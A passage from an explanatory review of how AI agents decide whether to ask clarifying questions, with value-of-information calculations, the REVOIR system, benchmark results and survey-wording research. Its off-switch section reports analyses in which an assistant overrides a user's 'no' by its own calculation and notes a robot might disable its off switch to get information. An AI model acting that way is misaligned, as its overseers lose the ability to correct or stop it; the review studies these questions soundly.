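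The trusting agent predicts a yes 80% of the time, after which its belief in deletion will be 1, and a no 20% of the time, after which it will be 0. Those beliefs average 0.8, which equals its belief before asking, as it should. But with the yes-bias of 60%, principals say yes 92% of the time, so the agent's belief after asking averages 0.92. Asking therefore makes the agent more convinced, on average, that people want their files deleted, even though what they want hasn't changed.

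Good's theorem still holds for the value the agent expects. By its own probabilities, the question is worth 8 points, so the agent is right to ask. The theorem doesn't guarantee a benefit if those probabilities are wrong, and the agent can't tell from the number of yeses alone that its response model is wrong.

The theorem has other premises that an AI agent might not meet. Neth's list includes that the agent maximises expected score and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating is often too slow to compute, and agents that ask a language model for new probabilities after each reply, as in Dong and colleagues' work, don't follow the rule exactly. To count as "free", the question must also leave the agent's options and the person's preferences unchanged.

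The agent must also be able to ignore the answer. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) studies agents that work with a range of probabilities and judge options by the worst case. It shows that free information can have negative value if such an agent has to act on it. The same can happen with ordinary probabilities. In the folder example, an agent that knows about the 60% yes-bias but has a rule to delete whenever the principal says yes still loses 2.8 points by asking.

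### REVOIR: asking, acting or waiting for a correction

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published in September 2026, describes a system called REVOIR that makes these calculations with a language model. In its question-answering version, it works as follows:

1. The model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores so that they add up to 1 and treats them as its belief.
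2. The model writes five candidate questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five intents.
3. REVOIR updates its belief after each simulated reply, drafts the answer it would then give, and estimates how well that answer would satisfy the user. The average, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
4. It compares the best question with acting immediately, and asks only if asking has the higher value.

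The cost depends on length. Messages are free up to a word limit that the user sets, and become steadily more expensive beyond it.

If the user can correct a mistake afterwards, the agent can also learn by acting. REVOIR then adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of being corrected as 1 minus the probability of the most likely hypothesis, so an agent that is 80% sure expects a correction 20% of the time. With this shortcut, an overconfident agent will also underestimate how often it needs correcting.

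Suppose the folder goes to a recycle bin, and a principal who wanted it kept notices and restores it, losing 3 points. Deleting without asking then scores $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 3 = 7.4$, which is more than the 7 points from asking a perfectly reliable principal. But if only half of the principals who wanted the folder kept notice before the bin empties, and the rest lose 90 points, the score falls to −1.3.

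REVOIR's first test was CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions with more than one reasonable meaning. For example, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. A language model played the user, and another graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and no corrections, answering immediately scored 0.495. REVOIR scored 0.537 with about two questions per conversation and 0.553 with between five and six. An agent that was given the right answer and reworded it scored 0.619, so REVOIR's higher score closed a little under half of the gap between answering immediately and knowing the answer.

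One competing method did slightly better, at 0.564, by generating 20 attempts at every step and taking a vote, but it used more than three times as much text. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, instead of using the calculation, higher reasoning effort led to very few questions and did not consistently improve its answers.

REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct it. At one setting of the word limits, it went from 5.2 questions per conversation to 2.4 questions and 1.2 corrections, and its score rose from 0.550 to 0.569. The other methods sought more clarification in total when corrections were available.

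Real users might correct the agent less reliably than the simulated user did. In a small check, human readers played the user and judged whether 89 final answers would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 and accepted 10 that it had rejected. According to the paper, six of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A person who misses such an error won't correct it, so acting first probably looks better in this simulation than it would in practice.

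The grading also rewarded answers that covered several meanings at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately with some reasoning, listed the actors from four versions of *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, and it scored higher than any method that asked questions because it tended to answer this way. Listing every option works for film trivia, but not when an agent must choose between incompatible actions, such as deleting or keeping a folder.

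The other test, ADAPT, was closer to an agent's work. REVOIR planned cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and was scored on the share of preferences the finished task satisfied. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for users it had not seen before. A model specially trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% overall and asked about five times as many questions.

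REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. The examples seem to explain most of that lead, because without them REVOIR only matched that agent, though it asked about one eleventh as many questions.

### What happens when users brush the agent off

Other REVOIR tests simulated a user who sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess." The user did this 20% of the time in tests with two Llama models, and between 30% and 90% of the time in further tests with the smaller one. REVOIR's user model never included such replies. REVOIR still had the highest score with both Llama models at the 20% rate when its answer was final. At the higher rates it held up well, while agents that decided for themselves when to ask got visibly worse.

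This is a fairly gentle test of a wrong response model. A brush-off wastes a question, but the agent can tell it has learned nothing. If principals brushed off a fraction $r$ of questions about the folder and otherwise answered correctly, asking would be worth $8(1-r)$. At 20% that is 6.4 points, compared with 2.8 when 20% of answers are wrong. Even with 80% brush-offs, the question would still be worth asking.

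False answers are much more harmful because the agent acts on them. Tang and colleagues point out that methods that plan with an explicit model of the user are sensitive to errors in that model. REVOIR simulates replies from a user who makes no mistakes, so a principal who says yes out of habit could cause it the same kind of loss that the trusting agent suffers in the folder example. The brush-off test can't measure how large that loss would be.

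### How much an answer teaches and how much it helps

Dong and colleagues had used the same basic calculation in January 2026, in a simpler setting where the agent chose its questions and final actions from fixed lists and could not be corrected after it acted. The table shows how the average score of their agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed with the penalty for each question in the game with animals and diseases. The researchers tuned the competing rules separately for each penalty.

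| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The agent lost only at the two highest penalties for asking, where even a small overestimate of a question's value can make it ask when it shouldn't. Choosing the question with the highest estimated value from several makes this worse, because that value is often overestimated. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities matched reality less well for medical diagnoses, where the stakes were higher, than for animals.

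A common alternative is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain. This measures how much a reply is likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty, which it expresses as entropy:

$$H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$$

An agent that is 80% sure the principal wants deletion has 0.72 bits of entropy, and an agent that is completely sure has none. If answers about the folder are wrong 10% of the time, one answer reduces the first agent's entropy by 0.36 bits on average.

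Information gain does not depend on what the agent will do with the answer. The same 0.36 bits are worth 5.4 points when the penalty for wrongly deleting the files is 90 points, but nothing when it is 900, because the agent would then archive the files even after a yes. An answer with a 35% error rate provides 0.04 bits but is worthless in both cases.

Value of information and information gain agree if the agent's only goal is to be sure of the user's intent. The REVOIR paper shows that its value of information becomes information gain when questions carry no penalty and the final action is scored by the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the true intent. The researchers also built a version of REVOIR that aimed for information gain, minus a penalty for messages. On CondAmbigQA with GPT-5.4-mini, this version and another that asked until it was sure enough scored close to REVOIR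 but asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions. With Llama-3.1-8B and generous word limits, the information-gain version asked roughly nine questions per conversation but never reached REVOIR's best score.

Choosing questions for their information gain therefore mostly wasted the user's time in this test. It could do more harm where some mistakes are much worse than others, since an agent with a limited number of questions might use them on the details it is least sure of and never ask about the one where a wrong guess could lose the files.

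### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an earlier AI safety paper, uses the same reasoning to work out when a machine would let a person stop it. The robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, where $U$ may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

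If the person always decides correctly, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

In the folder example, the action is deletion and switching off is archiving. The two quantities are $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ and $0.2 \times 90 = 18$. The incentive is the smaller one, 8, which equals the value of a reliable answer. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves compare the incentive to the value of information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is a good idea.

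The incentive shrinks when the person makes mistakes. The paper assumes noisily rational choice and gives the robot a bell-shaped belief about $U$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The incentive to wait becomes

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive when the robot is unsure and the person responds strongly to how good the action is, and less attractive when the robot is confident and the person often overrules it. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

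Designers can't solve this simply by making the robot very unsure. It would then wait for approval more readily, but it would also be worse at choosing useful actions.

Neth shows that even a small error rate can remove the incentive to ask. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who never errs is worth 40.5. If the user's reply is wrong with probability $e$, following it is worth $40.5 - 41e$, so asking and obeying is worse than booking without asking once the error rate passes about 1.2%. In the folder example, the error rate can reach 31% before asking stops being worthwhile, because asking there gains 8 points over the best alternative, compared with half a point for the hotel.

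Letting the assistant hear the reply and then decide doesn't restore the user's control. At a 2% error rate, a "no" lowers the assistant's belief that the user would like the hotel from 90% to about 16%. It still books the hotel, because the user gains 45 on average if they like it and loses only 5 if they don't. Neth argues that this undermines the purpose of the game, which was meant to make an uncertain robot defer even if its designers had failed to specify what people want. Its deference instead depends on its starting beliefs, which may be just as hard to specify.

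*The Veto Variable* (2026), however, summarises work by Milli and colleagues, who found that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their instructions literally. Both arguments can be right, because the benefit depends on the agent having a good model. An agent with a bad model will overrule people just as confidently.

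Tang and colleagues avoid relying on the agent's calculation for this. They treat permission as a fixed limit on what the agent may do, so no expected benefit can override a refusal. They also rule out any action with too high a chance of a severe loss. Under a 1% limit, for example, an agent that hears yes from a principal with a 10% error rate couldn't delete the folder, because there would still be a 2.7% chance of destroying files the principal wanted.

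Later work has changed other assumptions of the game. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the robot learn what a fallible person values from a series of choices. They still found that the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that a robot with another source of the same information might disable the switch, get the information, and only then decide.

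Garber and colleagues show that an assistant may have reason not to ask even a perfectly rational user, if the assistant knows something the user doesn't. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version the computer runs. Running old code on the new system does little harm, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer.

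If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user does best by saying yes on the new system and no on the old one, which scores 1 point on average. The pair scores 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. They score 2 if the assistant always asks and says what it knows, as in "This code only works on the new version. Shall I run it?", because the user can then say yes exactly when the code matches the system.

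## Deciding whether to check an answer, ask again or act without it

In the calculations so far, the agent either followed or ignored a single reply, but most agents have more options. Suppose the principal with the old folder answers wrongly 20% of the time, in either direction, and has just said yes to deletion. The agent's belief that the principal wants deletion rises from 0.8 to 0.94. That is above the 0.9 needed to make deleting better than archiving, but there is still a 6% chance that the principal wants the files. The agent could delete them now, ask the principal or someone else, look for evidence in the files, delete them in a way the principal can undo, or leave them alone.

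### What a second answer is worth

With one question, the agent scores 2.8 points on average, or 1.8 after the 1 point that asking costs. Now suppose it deletes only after two yeses, and the errors in the two replies are independent. A principal who wants deletion says yes twice with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. One who wants the files kept says yes twice by mistake with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The average score is

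$$0.8 \times 0.64 \times 10 \;-\; 0.2 \times 0.04 \times 90 = 5.12 - 0.72 = 4.4$$

The agent skips more deletions that the principal wanted, because one mistaken "no" is enough to stop it, but it wrongly deletes files only a fifth as often.

If the first answer is no, the agent's belief falls to 0.5. A yes to a second question would only bring it back to 0.8, so the agent archives without asking again. It asks a second question only after a first yes, which happens 68% of the time. Questions therefore deduct an average of 1.68 points, leaving a net value of 2.72, compared with 1.8 for a single question. A third question after two yeses would add no value, because even a no would leave the belief at 0.94 and the agent would still delete.

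A second question is less worthwhile when the first answer is more reliable. If each reply is wrong with probability $e$, the second question adds $10e(1-e)$ points and takes away $0.8-0.6e$ on average. Below an error rate of about 8%, the agent should accept the first yes. If the agent can ask twice, questioning the principal is worthwhile up to an error rate of about 33%, compared with 27% if it can ask only once.

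All of this assumes the second reply is new evidence. If it repeats the first one's error, perhaps because the principal is still picturing the wrong folder, the average score stays at 2.8 while the cost rises to 1.68. The net value falls to 1.12, and the agent would have done better to ask once. More generally, suppose the second reply copies the first with probability $c$ and is otherwise independent. The average score is then $4.4 - 1.6c$, and the second question is worth asking only if $c$ is below 0.575.

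An agent that asks again should therefore include information that might help a mistaken principal notice the mistake, such as a list of what is in the folder. Asking only "Are you sure?" gives the principal nothing new to consider.

### Other ways to settle a doubtful yes

The table compares the agent's options after a first yes, still assuming a 20% error rate. In every row, the agent archives after a first no.

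| After a first yes, the agent | Average score | Cost of asking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes at once | 2.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Asks the principal again, with independent errors | 4.4 | 1.68 | 2.72 |
| Asks the principal again, who repeats any error | 2.8 | 1.68 | 1.12 |
| Asks a colleague who is wrong 30% of the time | 3.4 | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| Checks when someone last opened the files | 4.32 | 1 | 3.32 |
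| Deletes to a recycle bin, and the principal notices half of the mistakes | 4.54 | 1 | 3.54 |

The colleague's errors are independent of the principal's, but the colleague isn't reliable enough to justify the interruption. A colleague who was wrong only 20% of the time would be as useful as an independent second answer from the principal, so a well-informed colleague is the better choice when the principal is likely to repeat an error.

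The row about checking the files assumes that someone has opened them in the past week in 60% of the cases where the principal wants them kept, and in 10% of the cases where the principal wants them deleted. This is a weak clue, but it takes none of the principal's time, and its errors don't depend on the principal's attention. Checks work best when a reply depends on a fact, such as which folder is out of date. They are less useful for finding out what the principal wants. The principal may still want last year's tax records, for example, even if nobody has opened them for months.

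The recycle bin row assumes, as before, that the principal loses 3 points by restoring the files and 90 by failing to notice the deletion. If the principal notices a fraction $n$ of wrong deletions, asking once and then using the bin scores $2.8 + 3.48n$. This is better than asking a second question if $n$ is above about 26%. If $n$ is above about 85%, the agent can skip the first question too and rely on the principal to restore the files, much as REVOIR asks less when it predicts that users will correct it.

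Leaving the files alone is best when the agent can't undo a mistake and can't easily get better evidence. It may also be the only option under a fixed limit on risk. If the limit is a 1% chance of destroying files the principal wants, two yeses are not enough because they leave a 1.5% chance, while three would leave 0.4%. An agent that won't ask three times should leave the files and tell the principal why.

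### How agents handle wrong answers in tests

An agent has to account for the chance that an answer is wrong to use any of these options well. Tests suggest that language-model agents often don't.

In *AMIGO*, the image-guessing test in which researchers reverse one answer, Gemma4-31B recovered most often, 59% of the time. Qwen3-VL recovered 52% of the time, and the other three models between 30% and 37%. The models were told to keep asking verification questions if the answers seemed inconsistent. The researchers used only dialogues in which the model had originally found the right image on good evidence, but some of the failures may still be ordinary variation, because a model that succeeds once won't succeed every time. Longer reasoning didn't help on the sets with the most similar images, where Gemma4-31B recovered 54.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 50.0% with it.

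A related skill is knowing when to stop asking. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short dialogues with six types of simulated user. Precise users have given enough information and refusing users won't give any more, so the model should answer both. It should generally ask another question when users are vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. The table shows how often four of the ten models tested made the right choice with four of the user types.

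| Model | Precise | Contradictory | Factually wrong | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 91.9% | 93.7% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 97.4% | 83.7% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 82.0% | 69.9% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.6% | 42.4% | 38.8% | 72.9% |

The models that did best with unreliable users did badly with precise ones, and vice versa. This looks more like a general tendency to ask or to answer than an ability to judge replies. Most models also got worse as the dialogues went on. GPT-4.1 fell from 78% on the first turn to 56% on the third, and Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 87% to 21%. Luo and colleagues attribute this decline to models answering too early. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

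Luo and colleagues then built ClarifyAgent, which guesses the user's type before deciding whether to ask. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the underlying model, average accuracy rose from 58% to 88%. Without the guess about the user, accuracy with contradictory users fell from 92% to 72%. But ClarifyAgent chose from the same six types used in the test. A principal who says yes out of habit isn't one of them, and would probably look like a precise user.

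Checking a reply against files or tools can also fail, because tools can be wrong. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on tasks such as customer service and search, adding faults to either the user's messages or the tool output. They designed the faults to leave every task solvable, but accuracy still fell by 20.8% on average. Among the user faults, contradictory instructions did the most damage. Vague ones did much less, probably because a model can often guess what the user means.

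Faulty tools did more harm than faulty users. On one set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without faults, 72% with user faults and 61% with tool faults. An agent therefore shouldn't treat a check as final. These results don't prove that agents handle unreliable people better than unreliable tools, because the two kinds of fault may not have been equally severe. Wang and colleagues also noticed that reasoning models tended to treat a faulty input as an important clue and build an elaborate explanation around it. An agent that does this with a mistaken yes will find reasons to believe the principal meant it.

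Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched for the users that agents handle worst. In their method, TIPER, a language model reads an agent's conversations with a simulated user, then rewrites the user's personality to make the agent fail more often. Other models reject personalities that would make the task impossible. For coding tasks, one tactic suggested to the rewriting model is to have the user confirm the agent's mistaken understanding so that the agent stops asking questions.

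Success rates fell in all 28 combinations of agent and task area, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. People who reviewed 150 of the failures judged that the task was still valid in 148 and identified an error by the agent in 143. Xie and colleagues also compared GPT-5.4's failures with its successes on the same tasks. When users gave little information or didn't correct the agent's wrong assumptions, the agent often trusted what they reported without checking it. This is an association, and other things about those users may have contributed.

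TIPER looks for the worst users it can find, so its results don't show how agents perform with typical ones. The results also depend on which model plays the user. When Xie and colleagues had two other models play the same personalities in telecom tasks, the drop shrank from 25 points to 4 or 5.

### How far simulated users can stand for people

Nearly all the evidence above comes from user simulators, programs that play the principal, and their mistakes can look like the agent's. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from an earlier benchmark with difficult users and found that in 28% of them the simulated user had made an error that mattered to the task.

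Even a simulator that follows its instructions may be easier to deal with than a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had the same agent serve 451 people and 31 simulators on 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulators wrote longer, politer messages than people did, supplied more details at once, and complained less when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear, so an agent that learned from GPT-4o how to interpret "I think so" would misjudge how much weight to give it from a person. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people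 compared with each other scored 92.7.

More realistic instructions may not fix this. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. The simulator then behaved more like a person in some ways, but its overall score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users can make an agent look worse as well as better. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks. On tasks the agent had never completed in five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. On tasks it had completed in three of five runs, it succeeded only 39% of the time. Chance probably explains part of the first gap, because some tasks that fail five times would succeed on the sixth attempt, but it is a less convincing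 explanation for the second.

In a separate comparison with no human users, the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76% depending on which model simulated the user. A small difference in success rate between two agents could therefore come from the choice of simulator.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results differed more from real ones for the second group, so a developer who relied on simulated users would be more likely to misjudge how well the agent works for that group.

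In both studies, researchers told participants what to want. This makes the comparison with simulators fair, but it leaves out people who are unsure what they want or who answer without caring. Neither study can therefore be used to estimate how often a principal's "yes" is wrong. The participants were also playing customers, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to settings such as coding.

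Simulators are still useful for comparing many agents cheaply and for finding faults, such as an agent's failure to recover from one reversed answer. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds. If the agents ask questions, the smaller set should include some whose right answers the researchers know.

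### Whether people catch mistakes later

Using the recycle bin instead of asking again makes sense only if the principal notices wrong deletions often enough. But clarifying questions may make people less watchful. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock.

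Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves. The assistant asked half of the participants about their preferences on two of the three parts, then made a recommendation that followed their answers. It gave the other half a recommendation without asking and picked the preferences at random. Everyone received one correct recommendation and two that each broke one requirement, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the recommendation with the requirements listed on the same screen.

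| | Without questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faults that participants named when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Faults that participants later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% |

Only the differences in the first three rows were statistically significant. Participants also reviewed correct recommendations faster after questions (53 seconds compared with 76), so the time the other group spent on faults doesn't fully explain the gap in reviewing time.

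When the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged and named 23% of the faults. When it was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted 43% unchanged and named 37% of the faults. People who answered no questions accepted 39% unchanged, close to the 43%, so most of the extra acceptance was on the topics the assistant had raised.

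Participants who answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied with it and felt that it understood their requirements better, rating its understanding 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 among those who didn't. They asked for changes to suit their preferences in 11% of cases, compared with 19%. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations, which avoided pointless revisions. Most didn't find the questions a burden.

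Participants who had answered questions opened the assistant's sources for 37% of recommendations, compared with 46% in the other group, but this difference was not significant. Trust in the assistant, the usefulness of its recommendations and the mental effort of judging them also did not differ significantly. However, participants who had answered questions reported less need to double-check, so a developer who asks users only how much they trust an agent could miss this change.

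The rise in acceptance of faulty recommendations probably overstates how many more faults people missed. When the assistant didn't ask questions, it guessed people's preferences, which gave people another reason to ask for changes. Someone who rejected a recommendation because they wanted to install the lock themselves might not have noticed its actual fault, the late delivery. The share of faults that people named is a better measure of what they caught, and the difference in that share with and without questions could be due to chance. The gap between topics has a similar problem, because the assistant matched people's preferences on the topics it asked about and guessed on the other one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a recommendation that fits.

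Even when participants later said they had noticed the problem, they had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might examine an apartment more carefully if they were going to live in it.

These results can give a rough idea of how much the recycle bin helps. Suppose principals restore wrongly deleted files as often as participants asked for changes to faulty recommendations, which was 61% of the time without a question and 48% after one. Deleting to the bin without asking would then score about 0.6 points. Asking once, and deleting only after a yes, would score 4.5, compared with 4.9 if the question hadn't made people less watchful. Asking is therefore still well worth losing 1 point, mainly because it reduces wrong deletions from 20% of cases to 4%. If principals restored only 30% of wrongly deleted files after a question, matching how often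 participants named the fault, asking would score 3.8.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the topics they have asked about, because people are least likely to find faults there. They also suggest prompting people to compare a recommendation with their requirements, though this takes effort and should be saved for the most important parts. In the folder example, suppose the principal said at the start that the signed contracts must stay, and the agent then asked whether to delete the drafts as well. The agent should itself check the drafts for contracts before deleting anything, because a principal who has just answered a question about the drafts may not look.

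## How wording, recommendations and choice of question shape the answer

Zheng and colleagues found that people check an assistant's work less carefully on topics the assistant has asked them about. A question can also change the answer through its wording, the options it lists, the option it recommends, or a topic it leaves out. Psychologists and survey researchers have measured some of these effects for decades, mostly by asking randomly chosen groups the same thing in different ways.

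### Loaded words and frames

The best-known experiment is Loftus and Palmer's *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974). They showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into", "hit" or "contacted" each other. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed" and 31.8 for "contacted".

In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of a crash and came back a week later to say whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none. The share who said they had seen glass was 32% among students whose speed question had used "smashed", 14% among those whose question had used "hit", and 12% among those who had answered no question about speed.

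The groups in the first experiment had only nine students each, but many later experiments confirmed that misleading information after an event distorts what people report. Psychologists have disagreed more about why this happens. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985), in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events*, showed people a man with a hammer and then had some of them read that he was holding a screwdriver. When these people had to choose between "hammer" and "wrench", they picked the hammer 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people who had not been misled. So most of them hadn't lost the original memory. When "screwdriver" was an option, some people probably chose it because they had never noticed the tool and had no reason to doubt what they had read.

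People with a clear memory of something important are harder to mislead. In *A Case Study of Eyewitness Memory of a Crime*, Yuille and Cutshall (1986) interviewed 13 people who had seen a real shooting several months earlier, and found that misleading questions had little effect. A principal who knows exactly what is in the old folder is probably harder to steer than one who has forgotten.

Wording can change choices as well as memories. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. The other group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. These options are equivalent to the first two, but only 22% took the certain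 one.

Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated this experiment across 36 samples and 6,344 people in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. The effect appeared again, at about half its original size. Researchers disagree about what it means. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and found that the effect disappeared when the options said "exactly". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) argued in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* that the effect persists when the ambiguity is removed.

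"Deleting the folder frees 40 gigabytes" and "Deleting the folder destroys 300 files" may both be true, but a principal may respond to them differently, either because people weigh losses more heavily than gains or because the second sentence sounds like a warning. Either way, an agent whose response model ignores the wording will treat the two answers as equally good evidence.

### Lists, statements and missing opinions

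*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) collects many wording experiments that Schuman and Presser ran inside real opinion surveys. One experiment repeated a test from 1940, in which 54% of Americans with an opinion said the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, but 75% said it should not allow them, although the two mean the same thing in practice. Schuman and Presser found gaps of roughly the same size in the 1970s, and Klein and colleagues found an even larger effect in their replication.

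Another of their experiments is directly relevant to agents that offer a list of options. They asked people what is the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was a listed option, 61.5% of people chose it, but when people had to answer in their own words, 4.6% gave an answer that fitted that description.

Adding a space for other answers does not stop the listed options from steering people's choices. Schuman and Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. They offered a second group four rarely named problems and told them they could name a different one if they preferred. About 2% of the first group had named any of the four, but 60% of the second group picked one of them.

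A list of options sometimes gets a truer answer than an open question, because people forget things when they answer in their own words and a list reminds them. But the agent learns only which of the listed options the person likes best, and someone who wants something else will usually settle for one of them.

People tend to agree with statements put to them. When Schuman and Presser asked one group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, 59.6% agreed. When they asked another group the reverse, 56.8% agreed. These figures total more than 100%, so at least some people in each group must have been ready to agree with either statement. Krosnick's review *Survey Research* (1999) averaged ten studies of this kind and found that 52% of people agreed with a statement while only 42% disagreed with its opposite, so the tendency to agree made a difference of about 10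 percentage points.

That is much less than the 86% of Anthropic's testers who approved a clearly dangerous command, probably because survey respondents answer each question once and have no task to get back to.

Questions can also produce opinions where there were none. When Schuman and Presser asked about a farm trade bill that almost nobody had heard of, about 30% of people gave a view. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, only about 10% did.

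A suggestion from an AI system seems to make this worse. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments in which Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro asked 3,132 people difficult questions, always letting them answer "I don't know". When an AI suggested a deliberately wrong answer, people said "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the suggestion, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for correct answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

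These questions had right answers, unlike questions about what someone wants. But a principal with no view about the old folder is in a similar position, and if the agent suggests an answer, the principal may reply with a confident "delete" instead of a useful "I don't mind".

### When a chatbot asks the leading questions

Chan and colleagues (2024) tested leading questions from a language model in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*. Two hundred people watched security footage of an armed robbery, and most then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the place where the robbers parked their car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

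People who answered these questions in a conversation with GPT-4 formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were not asked them, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered them in a written survey. The chatbot misled people in 36.4% of their responses. A week later, the number of false memories had not fallen.

The comparison with the survey is the new part, because both used the same misleading questions. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. This confirmation, which a written form can't give, may have caused the extra false memories, and any interviewer who did the same might have had a similar effect.

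In a follow-up with 180 people, *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a chatbot insert false details into a discussion of an article. This produced more false memories than a written summary containing false details. Neither experiment shows how often chatbots ask leading questions when nobody has told them to, and the first used a model that is now old. But many assistants confirm what users tell them. If a user hesitantly says "I think it's fine to delete" and the agent replies "Good, so you don't need anything in there", the user may give a firmer yes when asked again, even though the agent has learned nothing new.

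### Wording chosen to suit the response model

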